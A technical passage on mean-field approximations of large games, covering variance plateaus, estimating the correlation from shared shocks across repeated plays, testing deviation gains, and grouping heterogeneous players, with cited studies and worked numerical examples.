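
### Other causes of a plateau

A plateau can also mean that the players do not always settle on the same equilibrium, or that the aggregate never stops moving. Physicists saw the second case in simulations of many identical chaotic units that all react to the average of the group. Tanzi (2022), in *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators*, recounts how Kunihiko Kaneko expected the variance of this average over time to fall like 1/n. It did at first but then levelled off, which Kaneko called a violation of the law of large numbers. A later explanation was that the infinite system itself keeps changing, and a large finite system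 follows those changes. In an example from *Collective Behavior of Coupled Chaotic Maps*, the average alternates between two values. Its variance over all steps tends to a constant, but its variance over only the odd steps or only the even steps falls like 1/n.

Strong reactions can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, players go out with probability 1 − 1.5x if a share x went out the evening before. By evening 20, populations of up to about 100,000 are nearly always either all out or all at home, so the variance of the share going out across runs is close to 1/4. The variance on that evening falls like 1/n only once there are hundreds of millions of players. If only half the players, picked at random, reconsider each evening and the rest repeat their last choice, the population stops alternating between the two and the variance falls like 1/n at ordinary population sizes. *Globally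 coupled maps with asynchronous updating* reports that the 1/n scaling also returns in chaotic units that do not all update at once.

In a simulation, the analyst can find the cause of a plateau by switching off the shared shocks. *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes such a comparison for units that do not interact. The variance of their average fell like 1/n when each unit had its own noise, but levelled off beyond a certain number of units when they all had the same noise. If a plateau remains without shared shocks, the likely cause is several equilibria or strong reactions over time.

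Plotting the whole distribution of the aggregate also helps. *Globally Coupled Maps* traces one plateau in the variance to a distribution with two peaks, where the gap between the peaks keeps the variance from falling. In a game, two peaks could come from two kinds of weather or from two equilibria, and sorting the runs by weather shows which.

A slope between −1 and 0 can also have more than one cause. Unequal weights are the first thing to check, but *Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements* reports that moderate noise can make the variance fall more slowly than 1/n too, perhaps because the noise breaks up the units' common movement only gradually.

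### Comparing payoffs with the limit

From the same runs, the analyst compares the average payoff from each action with its value in the mean-field limit. If there is a shared state, the analyst should make this comparison separately for each state.

Measuring a small bias can take many simulation runs. For the payoff 1 − p² with q = 0.4, the bias is −0.24/n, while the standard deviation of the realised payoff is about 0.39/√n. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the bias takes about 6,700 runs with 100 opponents and 67,000 with 1,000. Most of this noise comes from the linear term in the Taylor expansion, u′(q)(M − q), whose average is zero. Subtracting that term from each run's payoff reduces the number of runs needed to about 50 for either number of opponents.

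### Why one play is not enough

Simulations contain only the shared uncertainty that the analyst puts in. To measure how much exists in reality, the analyst needs data from several plays of the game.

Suppose an analyst observes 1,000 players on one fine evening in the weather game, and 600 of them go out. If the analyst splits them at random into ten groups of 100, the share going out varies between groups about as much as it would if each player independently went out with probability 0.6, because the players' choices are independent once the weather is fixed. The usual 95% margin of error is 0.03, but the resulting range of 0.57 to 0.63 doesn't cover wet evenings, when the share is about 0.2.

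Data from a single evening can reveal uncertainty that only part of the population shares. If 100 towns have independent weather, the fraction of people who go out will be near 0.6 in about half of the towns and near 0.2 in the rest. But one evening's data would not reveal the effect of a national holiday that sends more people out everywhere.

Estimates of what players want can go wrong for the same reason. In the earlier game where the park's capacity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 and nobody knows which, 26.7% of players go out. The same share would go out if everyone knew the capacity was 2/3, so one evening's choices cannot distinguish the two cases. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015) use three stylized models in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* to show that data from a single date generally fail to account for decisions made under aggregate uncertainty. They recommend combining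 cross-sectional and time-series data to estimate the model, since each can be needed to interpret the other.

### Estimating the correlation from repeated plays

Suppose the analyst has K independent plays with n players each, and a share Mₖ goes out in play k. Two quantities are needed:

- the between-play variance B, which is the sum of the squared differences between the Mₖ and their mean, divided by K − 1;
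- the within-play variance W, which is the average of Mₖ(1 − Mₖ), multiplied by n/(n − 1).

Even without shared uncertainty, B would average W/n because of ordinary sampling error. The shared part is therefore about B − W/n, and the estimated correlation between two players in the same play is

ρ ≈ (B − W/n)/(B − W/n + W).

The earlier records of 1,000 players, assumed here to cover 20 plays, have a mean share of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 between plays. B is 0.0025, W is about 0.238 and W/n is 0.00024. The shared part is therefore 0.00226 and the correlation is about 0.0094, so by the earlier formula the effective number of players can never exceed about 106.

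This estimate is rough. If the shares are approximately normal, (K − 1)B divided by the true variance has a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). The relative error of B is therefore about √(2/(K − 1)), or 32% for K = 20. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.005 to 0.021, so the limit on the effective number could be anywhere between 48 and 200. Observing a million players in each play would hardly narrow this range. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 200 plays.

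Shared uncertainty is much easier to detect than to measure. If there were none, B would exceed 1.59 times W/n in only 5% of samples of 20 plays, and here B is more than ten times W/n. With 1,000 players per play, B would exceed the 1.59 threshold about 72% of the time even if the correlation were only 0.001.

The formula for the error depends on the shape of the distribution. If the shared state takes two equally likely values, as in the weather game, 20 plays give an error of only about 7%. Rare shocks are more dangerous because the analyst may see no sign of them. If something keeps everybody at home one evening in a hundred, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in a sample of 20 evenings.

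The plays must also be independent. If the shared state follows a simple autoregressive process with a correlation of 0.5 between successive evenings, 20 consecutive evenings give about as much information about the variance as 12 independent ones.

### Measuring the gain from deviating

To test a strategy, the analyst has all players but one follow it and looks for the remaining player's best reply. Because the others' strategies are fixed, this is a decision problem for a single player. In a small game, the analyst can solve it exactly by comparing actions or by working backwards from the last period. In a larger game, a learning algorithm can search for a good reply, but if it misses the best one, the analyst will underestimate how much the player could gain by switching strategies.

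Simulation noise can make the gain from deviating look larger than it is. In the going-out game with 101 players and q = 0.4, no player can gain by deviating. But if the analyst uses 100 simulation runs to estimate the payoff from going out and then picks whichever action looks better, the apparent gain averages about 0.002. Testing the chosen action on fresh runs removes this bias.

Cabannes and colleagues applied this kind of test to traffic, measuring how much drivers could gain on average by leaving the mean-field strategy. On two small standard networks, the approximation was generally very accurate with more than a few dozen vehicles. They also used the approximation to compute routes for over 14,000 vehicles on a model of Sioux Falls with 76 road links and 100 time steps.

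A few players can have much to gain from changing strategy even when the average gain is small, and a random sample may miss them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 players get 0.6 from staying home and the other ten get 0.9. If everyone goes out with probability 0.4, each of the ten could gain 0.12 by always staying home, but the average gain is only 0.0012. Testing 50 players chosen at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time. It is safer to test every type of player separately and report the largest gain as well as the average.

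Cheng's *Mean field regrets in discrete time games* shows that, under suitable assumptions, when a large game has a small average regret (the average amount players could gain by changing strategy), an approximate solution of the mean-field game describes the distribution of states and actions well. The equilibrium does not have to be unique.

### Games that are only approximately symmetric

Real players are rarely identical, and treating them as if they were creates an error that adding more players does not remove. Suppose half the players get 0.55 from staying home and half get 0.65. A model that gives everyone the average of 0.6 predicts that 40% go out. If everyone goes out with probability 0.4, players of the first type could gain 0.03 by always going out, and players of the second type could gain 0.02 by always staying home, whatever the population size. A model with two groups predicts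 that 45% go out, all from the first group, whose members go out with probability 0.9. If 1,000 players follow these strategies, nobody could gain as much as 0.0001 by switching to another.

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games that change only a little when players swap places, where two numbers, α and β, limit the change. They build a symmetric mean-field game from the original and prove that its equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium of the original, up to a bias from treating the players as interchangeable. Learning algorithms can find these approximate equilibria, though one of the guarantees requires monotonicity. Numerical experiments support these results.

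In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2026) derive error bounds for games whose players differ. They divide the players into groups and replace each group with identical players. The average gain from deviating is then at most the gain in the mean-field game plus two errors, one from the finite size of the groups and one from the differences within them. Splitting a group reduces the error from differences but increases the error from finite size.

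In their example, firms of two types pay different prices for raw material. Treating the types as two equal groups makes the bound on the finite-size error 41% larger than with a single group, but removes the error from differences between firms. The two-group model has the better bound once the number of firms exceeds a threshold proportional to

1/(α(1 − α)d²),

where α is now the share of firms of the first type and d is the difference in price. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the threshold. The threshold also contains constants that Cont and Hu do not calculate, and it compares upper bounds, so a model with the worse bound may still be the more accurate one.

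With many players, the suggested method for forming groups is K-means clustering, which minimises the average squared distance between players' characteristics and their group's mean. If one characteristic is spread evenly over an interval, the error from differences within groups is inversely proportional to the number of groups. Balancing this error against the finite-size error suggests that the number of groups should grow like n^(1/(d+1)), where d is now the combined dimension of a player's state and action and is at least three. For d = 3, a population 16 times as large needs only twice as many groups.
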